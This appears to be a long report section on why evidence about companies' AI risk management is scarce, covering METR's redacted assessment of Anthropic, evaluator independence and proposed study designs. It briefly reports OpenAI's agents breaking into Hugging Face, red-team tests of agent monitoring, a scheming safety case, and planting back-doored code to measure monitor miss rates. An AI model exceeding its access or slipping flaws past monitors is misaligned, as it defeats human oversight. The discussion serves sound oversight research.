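METR used this right fairly fully. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and states that the table and its notes elsewhere cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the pilot, in which companies removed supporting details without any note, because readers now know that evidence is missing and roughly where. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

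The redactions matter more because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy, and another expert might interpret the same evidence differently. Brinsa reports that the main estimate was the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that even people who had seen the evidence didn't all agree.

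Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had argued against this kind of secrecy in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists who don't profit from AI could join the discussion, and outsiders could judge the evaluators. A company that hired a lenient evaluator would find it harder to hide the fact if the evaluator had to show its evidence. Cotra accepted that redactions would make full transparency impossible, but the November assessment is much less transparent than she hoped evaluations would be.

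She has since had to work from the public version herself. Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Roughly, this requires progress to be twice as fast as before, with the speedup plausibly due to AI rather than extra computing power. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that the company has already met it. That conclusion is less secure if Tadepalli is right about computing power. Better data on Anthropic's computing power would help settle this, but the company considers that subject too sensitive to publish.

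### Comparing public and private risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to testing Anthropic's risk management, because they check how well the company assesses a risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR, which received additional non-public material, agreed with that conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate to support it. Anthropic's argument used a survey of how staff worked with the model, but the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

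METR wrote that, on the published evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. Later evidence, including its own tests, convinced METR that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. If Anthropic did so, the review would have changed how the company presented a risk, though not necessarily how it managed one.

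In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa describes the private version, which METR also read, as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

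The public statement may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference matters when a company's safety threshold depends on a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have found this discrepancy from Anthropic's public documents alone. It is probably the clearest example so far of what readers gain when an evaluator has access.

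Evaluators can also check whether a company gives honest reasons for its redactions. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions that Anthropic had made to its own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels broadly appropriate, although one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. No third party with access was available to make the same check in November, when Anthropic redacted text that METR had written.

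### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison shows the arrangement's main attraction, since an examiner who stays at a bank, or keeps coming back, can see whether staff really review refusals when no inspection is due, and can ask about a change soon after it happens. Apollo makes a similar argument from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The problem arose well before any model was ready for release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in making it, but its point about timing is sound.

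Repeated assessments would also make it harder for companies to answer selectively. If METR asked the same questions every six months, readers could see when a company stopped answering one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. METR can repeat its assessment of Anthropic, but another team would need the same access to do so.

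Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but a regulator can act on a confidential finding by ordering a bank to hold more capital or stop a line of business. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. It influences the company mainly through private persuasion and publication, so each redaction reduces METR's influence more than the same secrecy reduces a bank supervisor's.

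### Independence, staffing and authority

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, attacked the comparison in September, a month before the six METR employees started at Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't really independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't take away. Gyges also suspects that calling the arrangement a check may be an attempt to avoid real oversight.

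The argument about independence is based on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be unable to audit it. By that standard, METR might have to withdraw.

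METR is more financially independent than New York's hiring auditors, who depended on fees from their clients. According to Bot Mutiny, it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Anthropic did supply free tokens (units of AI use), which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR also acknowledges using access and tokens from several companies in its wider research and engineering. Even an evaluator that can do without a company's fees may find it difficult to give up this access, because nobody else can provide it.

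METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It told the public that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and later that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about both. However, METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low. Its independence will be tested more if it concludes that a partner's risk is unacceptably high and the company disagrees.

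Staffing is easier to improve than independence. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to hire more people. The November assessment took 2.5 people 11 weeks. That was enough to study one trend at one company, but checking how Anthropic carries out its whole safety framework would take many more people, with enough expertise to recognise a misleading answer.

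Outside evaluators' limited authority is the hardest part of answering the problem of Gyges, Plato's example of someone who does wrong because he can act unseen. Anthropic chose to let METR in and could ask it to leave. Because the company has announced the arrangement publicly, ending it now would be more embarrassing than leaving the pilot would have been, but embarrassment is a weak penalty for a company with something worse to hide. METR itself told readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that the public should not rely on it for formal oversight. News coverage can give a different impression. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) calls METR "an independent monitoring group", which sounds like a body with a standing right to monitor.

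Outsiders can demand little from AI companies, as a committee of the British House of Commons found. Its chair wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's assessment. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

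## What the seven cases have in common, and which explanations of scarcity they support

The attempts described so far differ most in who could refuse to cooperate. Anyone can read an annual report, but a researcher needs a company's permission to sit in on its meetings.

| Case | Who or what was studied | Data | Who controlled access | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews in British finance | Nine employees at nine firms, none from a risk team | Interviews | Participants and cautious employers | Adoption, some self-reported use |
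| Review of 161 studies | People who build AI, mostly in the West | Mostly interviews and surveys | Participants, sometimes employers | Self-reported use, observed use in a few studies |
| Studies inside companies | Staff at a technology organisation, IBM and Siemens | Meetings, interviews, some documents | The company | Use |
| Public statements | 200 of the largest listed companies | Reports, policies, websites | Nobody, but companies chose what to publish | Adoption at most, often only acknowledgement |
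| Graded safety frameworks | Twelve frontier developers | Published frameworks | Nobody, but companies chose what to publish | Adoption |
| New York's hiring law | Employers, vendors and auditors | Published audits, interviews | Employers and vendors | Adoption, plus results without a comparison |
| Outside evaluators | Frontier developers | Internal data, model tests, staff | The company, through access terms | Use, plus tests of some controls |

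Every case contains some evidence of adoption. Almost all evidence of use beyond self-reports comes from researchers and evaluators whom a company let in. No case shows that a procedure reduced harm. The closest attempts are the "sticky stories" experiment, which counted the kinds of harm developers listed, and METR's exercises, which tested for gaps in the monitoring of AI agents.

No single explanation accounts for this pattern. Limits on access and publication explain much of the lack of evidence of use, and academic incentives help to explain the surplus of frameworks. The rarity of some harms makes precautions against catastrophe hard to evaluate, but it does little to explain the lack of evidence in lending or hiring. The field's youth and inconsistent terminology explain less than they first seem to.

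### Companies withhold access

If lack of access were the only reason evidence is scarce, evidence would improve wherever researchers gained access to companies, and employees would supply most of it because they already have access.

Evidence does improve with access. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) argue in *Engaged AI Governance* that research concentrates on regulation and company policy because these are easier to reach than the work of development teams, which companies protect from competitors. METR's record shows that an evaluator can do little without the developer's cooperation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Testing these models requires no permission, but the tests don't show, for example,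 who at DeepSeek decides whether to release a model.

This explanation doesn't account for the scarcity of studies by companies' own employees, who already have access. A bank, for example, doesn't need an outsider's permission to count how many refusals its loan officers reverse. About a fifth of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed have an author with an industry affiliation, yet only three of the 161 used contextual inquiry.

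Jarvers could study governance from the inside because he is the AI governance officer of a startup, which has about ten people in development and related roles. He took 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act, ran a workshop in which the developers worked out how to meet them, and tracked what happened to three of the requirements. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, but the participants were still discussing governance with the colleague responsible for it.

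Access can also be partial, so that investigators inside a company still lack some of what they need. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

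### What companies let researchers publish

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the clearest sign that access alone doesn't produce public evidence. METR saw the data, but Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. But if such restrictions were the main problem, the public would rarely hear unwelcome conclusions from people who had seen confidential material.

Some companies have accepted published criticism. METR (2026) used non-public material and still published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. IBM approved a study that names the company and describes controls its developers distrusted. METR's November assessment, however, included the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

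But these are only the cases that became public. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) began as an internal study of eleven teams at a software organisation, in which an employee interviewed colleagues as part of the job. The decision to write an academic paper came after the data collection, and the organisation reviewed the findings and authorised publication. Other companies may have similar studies that they never released.

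Such selection could badly distort the published record. Suppose companies run 100 internal studies of their AI controls, and half find that the controls work. If they publish 20 of the 50 favourable studies and five of the 50 unfavourable ones, readers will see 25 studies, 80 per cent of them favourable. These figures are invented. Nobody has the real ones, because outsiders cannot count the studies that companies keep private.

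Protecting participants also removes information. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms, because their field is so small that readers could identify the people they interviewed from more detail. This precaution is reasonable, and the interviews might not have happened without it. But without those details, another researcher can't return to the same organisations to see what changed, or tell whether two studies describe the same organisation.

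### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblower rules

Employees commonly sign contracts that forbid them to disclose confidential information, and a researcher's promise of anonymity doesn't release them from that obligation. Someone at the bank can probably describe their job in general terms without much risk, but handing over the minutes of the committee that approved the credit-scoring model would be riskier. This may be one reason why the literature contains many more interviews than internal records.

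Some agreements still bind employees after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice after it became public. Former employees could be unusually candid sources because they no longer depend on their managers, but an agreement like this gives them a strong financial reason to refuse an interview.

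Whistleblower laws give researchers limited help. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not conversations with academics.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Someone who knows only that a review committee meets every month and never changes anything may have no such belief. Whistleblower rules are designed to expose wrongdoing rather than the routine practices that researchers mostly want to know about.

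Deng and colleagues mention two studies that recommend whistleblower programmes for practitioners whose internal complaints lead to no action. How nonprofits, journalists or other outsiders could support such programmes remains an open question.

Companies also have legal worries. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle disclosure that a court or regulator compels, and note that developers may fear an assessment will uncover improprieties. A cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write such findings down. If so, confidentiality could reduce the evidence that exists inside companies as well as the evidence that gets out.

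Some secrecy comes from privacy and compliance rules rather than concern for the company's reputation. All the studies of responsible AI in healthcare that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that these rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians or other medical stakeholders. A hospital supplier that wanted to open its records to researchers would face the same rules.

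### Frameworks are cheaper and safer to publish

A researcher can write a framework without needing anyone else's cooperation. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, describe how this affects safety science, the study of how organisations prevent accidents. Academic programmes demand a novel contribution and recognise a new method more readily than a new observation. The result, they write, is thousands of theses that each present a new way of analysing hazards. Most of these methods are never adopted, but a researcher whose method is adopted can build a career refining it.

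AI researchers can also simulate participants with a language model, an even easier substitute for fieldwork. The lending stress test in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* involved no lenders. GPT-5.5 wrote all 120 responses, playing roles such as an executive or a system owner, and a language model scored them. The paper states that it isn't trying to predict how real people would behave. Simulation is a reasonable way to look for weak points in a framework before a bank tries it, but it can't show what happens when a bank uses the framework.

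Fieldwork is also supposed to be slower. The gap between the end of data collection and publication gives only modest support to that idea.

| Study | Data collection ended | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee, interviews | August 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| Nahar and colleagues, observation | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months |
| Deng and colleagues, literature review | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
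| *Unmitigated?*, company documents | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months |
| METR, pilot with four companies | March 2026 | May 2026 | 2 months |

The document study took half as long as McGee's interviews, but the literature review took longer than either. Nahar and colleagues took the longest, but they also built a tool and ran an experiment before publishing. Their 22 hours of observation amount to less than three working days. METR was fastest, even though it had to negotiate privileged access, because it has full-time staff and published its own report.

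The larger difference may be the risk of ending up with no data. A researcher who plans to study annual reports knows they will be available, while one who plans to observe a company may negotiate for a year and then be refused. A doctoral student with a deadline has good reason to choose the reports.

Delay matters more for some findings than for others. *Unmitigated?* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents could handle tasks roughly nine times as long after a 22-month delay. Data scientists who ignored a risk template in 2023 may well ignore one today, but the template would need to cover different risks.

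Incentives can't fully explain the scarcity, because the academics who face them also do fieldwork. Of the 161 papers in the review, 87 per cent have at least one academic author, and the number published each year grew quickly until 2024. Incentives explain the type of empirical research better than its absence, since they seem to push researchers towards a round of interviews that fits into one paper rather than a year inside one company.

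### Is the practice too young to study?

Evidence is scarce partly because the practices are new. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and METR's first embedded exercise took place in March 2026, so nobody could have ten years of evidence on either. But banks have checked statistical models for decades, and AI is no longer confined to a few early adopters. According to census figures cited in *Unmitigated?*, 42 per cent of US companies with at least 250 employees used AI by August 2026, up from 33 per cent in January.

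Safety science is an older field, yet Rae and colleagues argue that it doesn't have much better evidence, which suggests that youth isn't the main cause of the scarcity. They write that systematic reviews find many publications on any safety theory but very few evaluations of interventions, most of them poor. The shortage isn't due to a lack of effort, since the journal *Safety Science* alone published more than a thousand articles in five years and rejected more than five thousand, according to their abstract.

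Their example of safety cases is especially relevant to AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The journal first mentioned safety cases in 1996, when they were already common in industry. They are now central to approving systems in aviation, rail and nuclear power. Researchers developed rules for reviewing the arguments and a notation for writing them down. In 2016, a review that some of those researchers co-wrote still called for research on whether safety cases are effective.

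AI researchers have borrowed from this literature. The system theoretic process analysis that Rismani and colleagues showed to practitioners comes from an accident model published in 2004, and Rae and colleagues say the model has not advanced theoretically since. Graders of frontier safety frameworks also took many of their criteria from aviation and nuclear power. These industries have impressive safety records, but the records don't show which practices produced them.

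The manifesto is a polemic, and Rae and colleagues chose its examples to make a point. They call the examples representative but don't count how often the pattern occurs. Still, as safety researchers, they had little to gain by telling their colleagues that the field is degenerate, and the reviews they cite support their complaint about evaluations.

Enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of an organisation's risks together, has somewhat better evidence on outcomes. Hoyt and Liebenberg's *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011) found that US insurers that used it were worth roughly 20 per cent more than comparable insurers that did not. They identified users by searching company reports and news coverage for evidence of adoption. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov's *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (2011) instead used a credit rating agency's assessments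 of insurers' risk management. It found that value rose with the quality of traditional risk management, but insurers that also adopted the enterprise-wide version were worth no more.

Researchers could make these comparisons because every listed insurer has a market value. But market value measures benefits to shareholders, and a bank could raise its market value while wrongly refusing thousands of borrowers. Well-run insurers may also simply be more likely to adopt new management practices.

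Older research on risk management may depend less on interviews. McGee cites a review of research on risk management in small and medium-sized companies in which about half of the empirical papers were qualitative. A third of those, or about one in six of the empirical papers, relied on interviews alone. Among the studies of responsible AI, 106 of 161 used interviews, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because some of the 106 also used other methods.

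Youth therefore explains why some AI practices have no track record, but waiting won't necessarily produce one. Safety cases had twenty years.

### The work is scattered under different names

This explanation accounts well for one result, the difference between two literature searches. A search for empirical work on organisational AI governance found three papers, while Deng and colleagues, who searched for work on responsible AI over a longer period, found 161.

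Company documents have the same problem. *Unmitigated?* describes a record spread across document types, formats and vocabularies. A bank may discuss its credit-scoring model under fair lending in one report and under model validation in another.

Differences in terminology make the literature look smaller than it is, especially at the lower grades of evidence. But a better search can only find research that somebody has done, and the 161 studies are still mostly self-report. Terminology also can't explain the shortage of evidence about frontier developers, since METR's reports are easy to find.

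### Harms are too rare or poorly recorded

Evidence of effectiveness can be scarce even where harm is common, so rarity alone doesn't explain the scarcity. Employers covered by New York's hiring law reject applicants every day, and auditors calculate selection rates from those decisions. Researchers still can't tell whether the law made hiring fairer, because nobody designed the records for that purpose. They include no figures from before the law and no comparison with human recruiters.

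Rarity is a much better explanation for frontier developers. *Unmitigated?* notes that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so there are no base rates (figures for how often a harm normally occurs). AI systems also change so quickly that past incidents are a poor guide to future ones, and even a complete record of failures in 2024 might be little help in predicting how the models of 2026 will fail.

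The incomplete record makes this worse. Deng and colleagues find that AI development has no robust equivalent to the structured incident reviews in safety-critical industries. When a model fails at one company, others may learn little beyond what appears in the news.

With better records, researchers can estimate how companies respond to a rule, as they have for climate reporting. *Unmitigated?* cites research finding that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after they were required to report them. Researchers could estimate this because emissions have a common unit and similar companies elsewhere had no such duty. In the seven cases, the closest thing to a common unit is the impact ratio from a hiring audit, and auditors disagreed about how to calculate it.

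When accidents are too rare to count, Rae and colleagues recommend measuring whether the mechanism that should prevent them operates. METR did roughly this when it tested companies' monitoring of AI agents by attacking it. A monitor that misses an attack in a test may also miss a real one, so such tests can reveal weaknesses before an accident happens.

### In defence of conceptual work

Researchers need categories before they can collect evidence, so the complaint that theory outweighs evidence can be unfair to theory. Without categories, a researcher studying a bank won't know whether a loan officer's second look at a refusal counts as mitigation, monitoring or ordinary lending. *Unmitigated?* could count acknowledgements only because someone had already sorted AI risks into 24 types, and the graders of safety frameworks needed 65 criteria before they could assign any scores. Climate reporting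 also became easier to compare after companies had a common vocabulary.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that without a shared list of unresolved problems, different groups risk duplicating work and building on flawed assumptions. The paper's list separates problems on which scientists disagree from those where everyone agrees on what to do but organisations fail to do it. This distinction helps direct fieldwork, because observing a company is a good way to study the second kind of problem but a poor way to settle a scientific disagreement. The paper also warns that areas with few listed problems may be ones that nobody has examined closely.

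New practices also have to be proposed before anyone can observe them. METR proposed assessing whole companies a few months before it began its pilot with four of them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos needed a procedure for translating the AI Act into tasks before they could watch developers use that procedure.

Rae and colleagues would accept part of this defence. They want researchers to investigate and theorise before they measure, and they complain about surveys that measure "safety climate" without establishing what it is. They also object to methods invented by people who haven't studied how the work is done. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos make a similar distinction, writing that there is no shortage of frameworks but little evidence of how they work when a team uses them.

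The defence is therefore strongest for concepts that researchers or companies later use. It is weaker for another list of recommended measures, because hardly anyone has checked which of the hundreds of existing recommendations companies follow.

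## Studies that would fill the gap

Researchers who want to find out which recommendations companies follow, and whether they work, can start with the questions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Published in April 2026, the paper lists 39 unresolved problems and who is best placed to tackle each one. It classes 12 of them as failures to implement what experts already agree on. Another is how to judge whether controls on frontier AI work, given that the evidence on their effectiveness is "severely limited". The paper deliberately offers no solutions, and it doesn't design the studies.

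Six designs would cover most of what is missing. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Study | Question | Data | Cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding the 161 studies | How much existing research is about risk decisions, and how good is it? | Published papers | Three months of one person's time | Any two researchers |
| Repeated survey | How many firms follow their own procedures, and is that changing? | Three informants per firm, plus documents | Over a year of one person's time per round of 100 firms | A statistics office or regulator |
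| Following single decisions | Does a risk assessment change what a company does? | Meetings, drafts, minutes | Six months to a year per company | Academics or embedded evaluators |
| Before and after a legal duty | Does the duty change behaviour or reduce harm? | The same measurements for covered and uncovered firms | One to two years of analysis, if the data exist | Economists with access to a regulator's data |
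| Randomised trial | Does a review procedure prevent mistakes? | Outcomes from teams assigned at random | Mostly the company's staff time | A large company with outside researchers |
| Planted flaws | Do reviewers catch what they are supposed to catch? | Sample risk assessments with known faults | A few months | Companies, evaluators or regulators |

### Recoding the papers that exist

The easiest study would re-examine the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' database, which needs no company's permission. Deng and colleagues describe the database as open source, although their paper withheld the link during peer review. Two new coders could read each study and record which risk activity it covers, whether any participant had the power to accept a risk or stop a launch, and whether the researchers checked what people told them against another source. They would also classify the evidence as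 evidence of adoption, use or effectiveness. At 90 minutes per paper, the two coders would need about 480 hours in total.

The main threat to the study's validity is that the papers were collected for another purpose. The original search left out the word "risk", so the coders should run a second search with terms such as "risk management" and "model validation", and include regulators' reports. If they also counted the conceptual papers that the same search found, they could quantify McGee's claim that conceptual work predominates. Both coders should grade every paper separately, because distinguishing adoption from use will often require judgement.

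### Three informants per firm, and a document

The main weakness of existing surveys is that most recruit individuals, so nobody can compare what colleagues say about the same employer. Sample size is a lesser problem, since the 28 surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed had 201 participants on average.

A better survey would draw firms at random from a business register and question three people at each: a developer, someone from the risk or compliance team, and a manager who approves launches. It would ask about events rather than policies, with questions like "When did someone last delay a launch because of a risk, and what happened next?" The researchers would then ask for a record of that event, such as the minutes of the meeting, and return to the same firms two years later. They would also report disagreements within a firm as findings, for example when a bank's risk team describes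 a monthly check on the credit-scoring model and its developers have never heard of one.

If each interview takes four hours, including arranging and coding it, and the documents take another ten hours per firm, a round of 100 firms would take 2,200 hours.

Refusals are the biggest threat to a survey of how firms manage AI risk. Suppose researchers invite 300 firms, 100 take part, and 70 of those monitor their models after launch. That is 70 per cent of participants, but the share of all 300 could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if none of the firms that refused monitors its models, to 90 per cent, if all of them do. Inviting more firms would not narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same.

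A public body with the power to require answers should survey companies on how they manage AI risk. A statistics office legally barred from passing answers to enforcement staff would probably learn more than a regulator that can fine the companies.

### Following one decision through a company

A survey can establish that a review took place, but it is a poor way to find out whether it mattered. A researcher could find that out by following a single decision from the first proposal until some months after the launch.

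At the bank, the researcher would pick a new model from the register before anyone knew how its review would turn out, attend the meetings and keep every version of the launch plan. If the risk team asked for separate error rates for young applicants, and the next version included them and moved the launch back three weeks, the review changed the plan. The review probably had no effect if the committee approved a plan that the product team had already announced to customers.

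People may behave better while someone is watching, so the researcher should also examine decisions from the year before the study, using records that staff wrote when they weren't expecting a visitor. The researcher should choose the cases, because the company will tend to offer its tidiest projects.

Researchers may find it harder to publish these studies than to get access to companies. Do-Ngoc and Carmel could replace their interviewees' names with letter codes, but outsiders could identify a company by looking up the date and product name of a launch. To make this harder, researchers could wait a year or two and publish decisions from several companies together. Embedded evaluators already see much of the necessary material, though their access terms may prevent them from describing it.

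A dozen such cases would be too few to show how often reviews change decisions across an industry, but they could show which records contain evidence of a real change. A larger study could then count those changes.

### How difference-in-differences works

The fourth design takes advantage of a new law. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring its listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. If their emissions then fell, the law might be the reason, but so might fuel prices or a weak economy. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a similar group that the law doesn't cover:

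effect = (covered firms after − covered firms before) − (other firms after − other firms before)

If covered firms' emissions fell from 100 to 88 while other firms' fell from 100 to 96, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 8 (12 − 4).

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 UK firms with 104 listed firms in other European countries between 2009 and 2018. The UK firms cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of production cost fell by about 13 per cent, so they didn't cut emissions simply by producing less. Their gross margins didn't change significantly.

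The data were unusually good. Factories and mills in the European Union's carbon market already had to report their emissions to a public register, and accredited outsiders verified the figures. The UK law only required each company to add up figures that were already public for each plant, and the rules for measuring emissions appear to have stayed the same when it was introduced. The researchers therefore had several years of reliable figures for both groups from before the law.

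The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have moved together without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the law. The gap between them was steady and close to zero in the three years before it, though the trends may have differed further back. Using only the steadier years, Downar and colleagues got estimates of roughly 5 to 10 per cent. They left out power stations, which faced a separate British carbon charge from 2013, and they accept that some other event could still have affected UK firms that year.

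Other choices gave larger estimates. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14 to 18 per cent. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) studied the same law in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* and found a cut of about 16 per cent, using emissions that companies had reported voluntarily and estimates by private organisations. All the estimates show a cut, so the law probably reduced emissions, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

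It is also unclear how long the reduction lasted. In the 2021 analysis, the UK firms' advantage lasted about two years before the groups converged. A study of whether AI reporting has a lasting effect should therefore measure for longer than two years.

### What the AI equivalent would need

A similar study of AI would need an outcome measured the same way before and after the duty began, comparable firms that the duty doesn't cover, and no other rule that affected only one of the two groups at about the same time.

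Lending comes fairly close. Suppose one country requires banks to have a person review borderline refusals, and a neighbouring country doesn't. Where credit registers record applications and repayments across lenders, researchers could count people who were refused by one bank, accepted by another, and then repaid the loan. The records would go back years before the law. They would miss people who never found another lender, and refusal may have hurt those people most, but the same gap would exist in both countries, before and after the law.

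Frontier developers are much less suited to this kind of study. California's SB 53 places its fullest duties on the large ones, and the smaller ones differ from them in almost every respect, so they make a poor comparison group. European rules arrived at around the same time, which makes the effect of SB 53 hard to isolate. Downar and colleagues managed with 24 covered firms because every firm produced an informative number every year, but no frontier developer publishes anything comparable about its safety.

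### Assigning review procedures at random

A company can test a procedure without waiting for a law by introducing it in some teams before others, choosing the order by lottery, and comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting. Managers have less reason to object because every team eventually gets the procedure, and the lottery makes it unlikely that the keenest teams all go first.

The number of cases such a trial needs depends on how common the mistake is and how much the procedure helps. If the share of cases with a mistake falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

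*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its power), and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none (its significance level).

For the bank whose branches wrongly refuse 55 of every 1,000 applicants without a human review and 40 with one, the formula gives about 3,150 applicants per group. But the bank would assign whole branches to each group, and applicants at the same branch resemble each other. If each branch has 200 applicants and 1 per cent of the variation lies between branches, the requirement roughly triples to 9,400 applicants, or nearly 50 branches, per group. A large bank could do this, but it would still have to lend to some people it meant to refuse, or use a credit register, to learn which refusals were wrong.

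The main threat to the trial is that staff will carry the procedure from one team to another. A loan officer who moves from a branch with the review to one without it may keep up the habit, which would make the procedure look less useful than it is. A company might also withhold a disappointing result, so before the trial starts, outside researchers should register it publicly and secure the right to publish.

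### Planting known flaws

Where harm is too rare to count, researchers can test an intermediate outcome, as Rae and colleagues advise. An intermediate outcome is a step that has to work for the procedure to prevent harm. For example, researchers could write sample risk assessments with known flaws and see which flaws the reviewers find.

Ordinary reviews can't show what share of flaws reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" relative to the rigour a deployment decision demands, and attributed them to the state of the field rather than to the company. The review shows that real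 risk arguments contain gaps, but not how many the reviewers missed.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) offers a template for testing reviews of risk assessments. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. That is a bad sign for risk assessments, which often fail because of what they leave out. A reviewer at a bank may spot a wrong default rate more easily than a missing recession test.

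Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but a study of risk reviewers should, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every flaw and still be useless. The sample should therefore include some sound assessments.

The planted flaws also have to be fair. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can detect flaws in machine learning experiments, had human reviewers compare the original design with the altered one and choose the sounder. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential. The same check would remove planted flaws that experienced risk managers consider trivial.

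Companies could also run such tests on live systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that developers report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Monitors and reviewers need to be tested together because less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If the monitors flag 80 per cent of flaws and people catch 90 per cent of those, 28 per cent still get through, while a test of the human reviewers alone would suggest 10 per cent. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the fix, since a flaw caught after a month may already have done damage. US regulators already require comparable tests in other high-risk sectors.

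These studies are small. To detect an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent of flaws caught, researchers would need about 150 flaws per group, or somewhat more if the flaws share documents and reviewers. The main weakness is that success in the test may not carry over to ordinary work. Reviewers who know about a test will try harder, so researchers should add some flaws to ordinary work unannounced, and one person should know about them and be able to stop a faulty launch. A reviewer may also find every flaw in an assessment but lack the authority to delay anything, and only the study of single decisions would reveal this.

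### What incident counts can and can't answer

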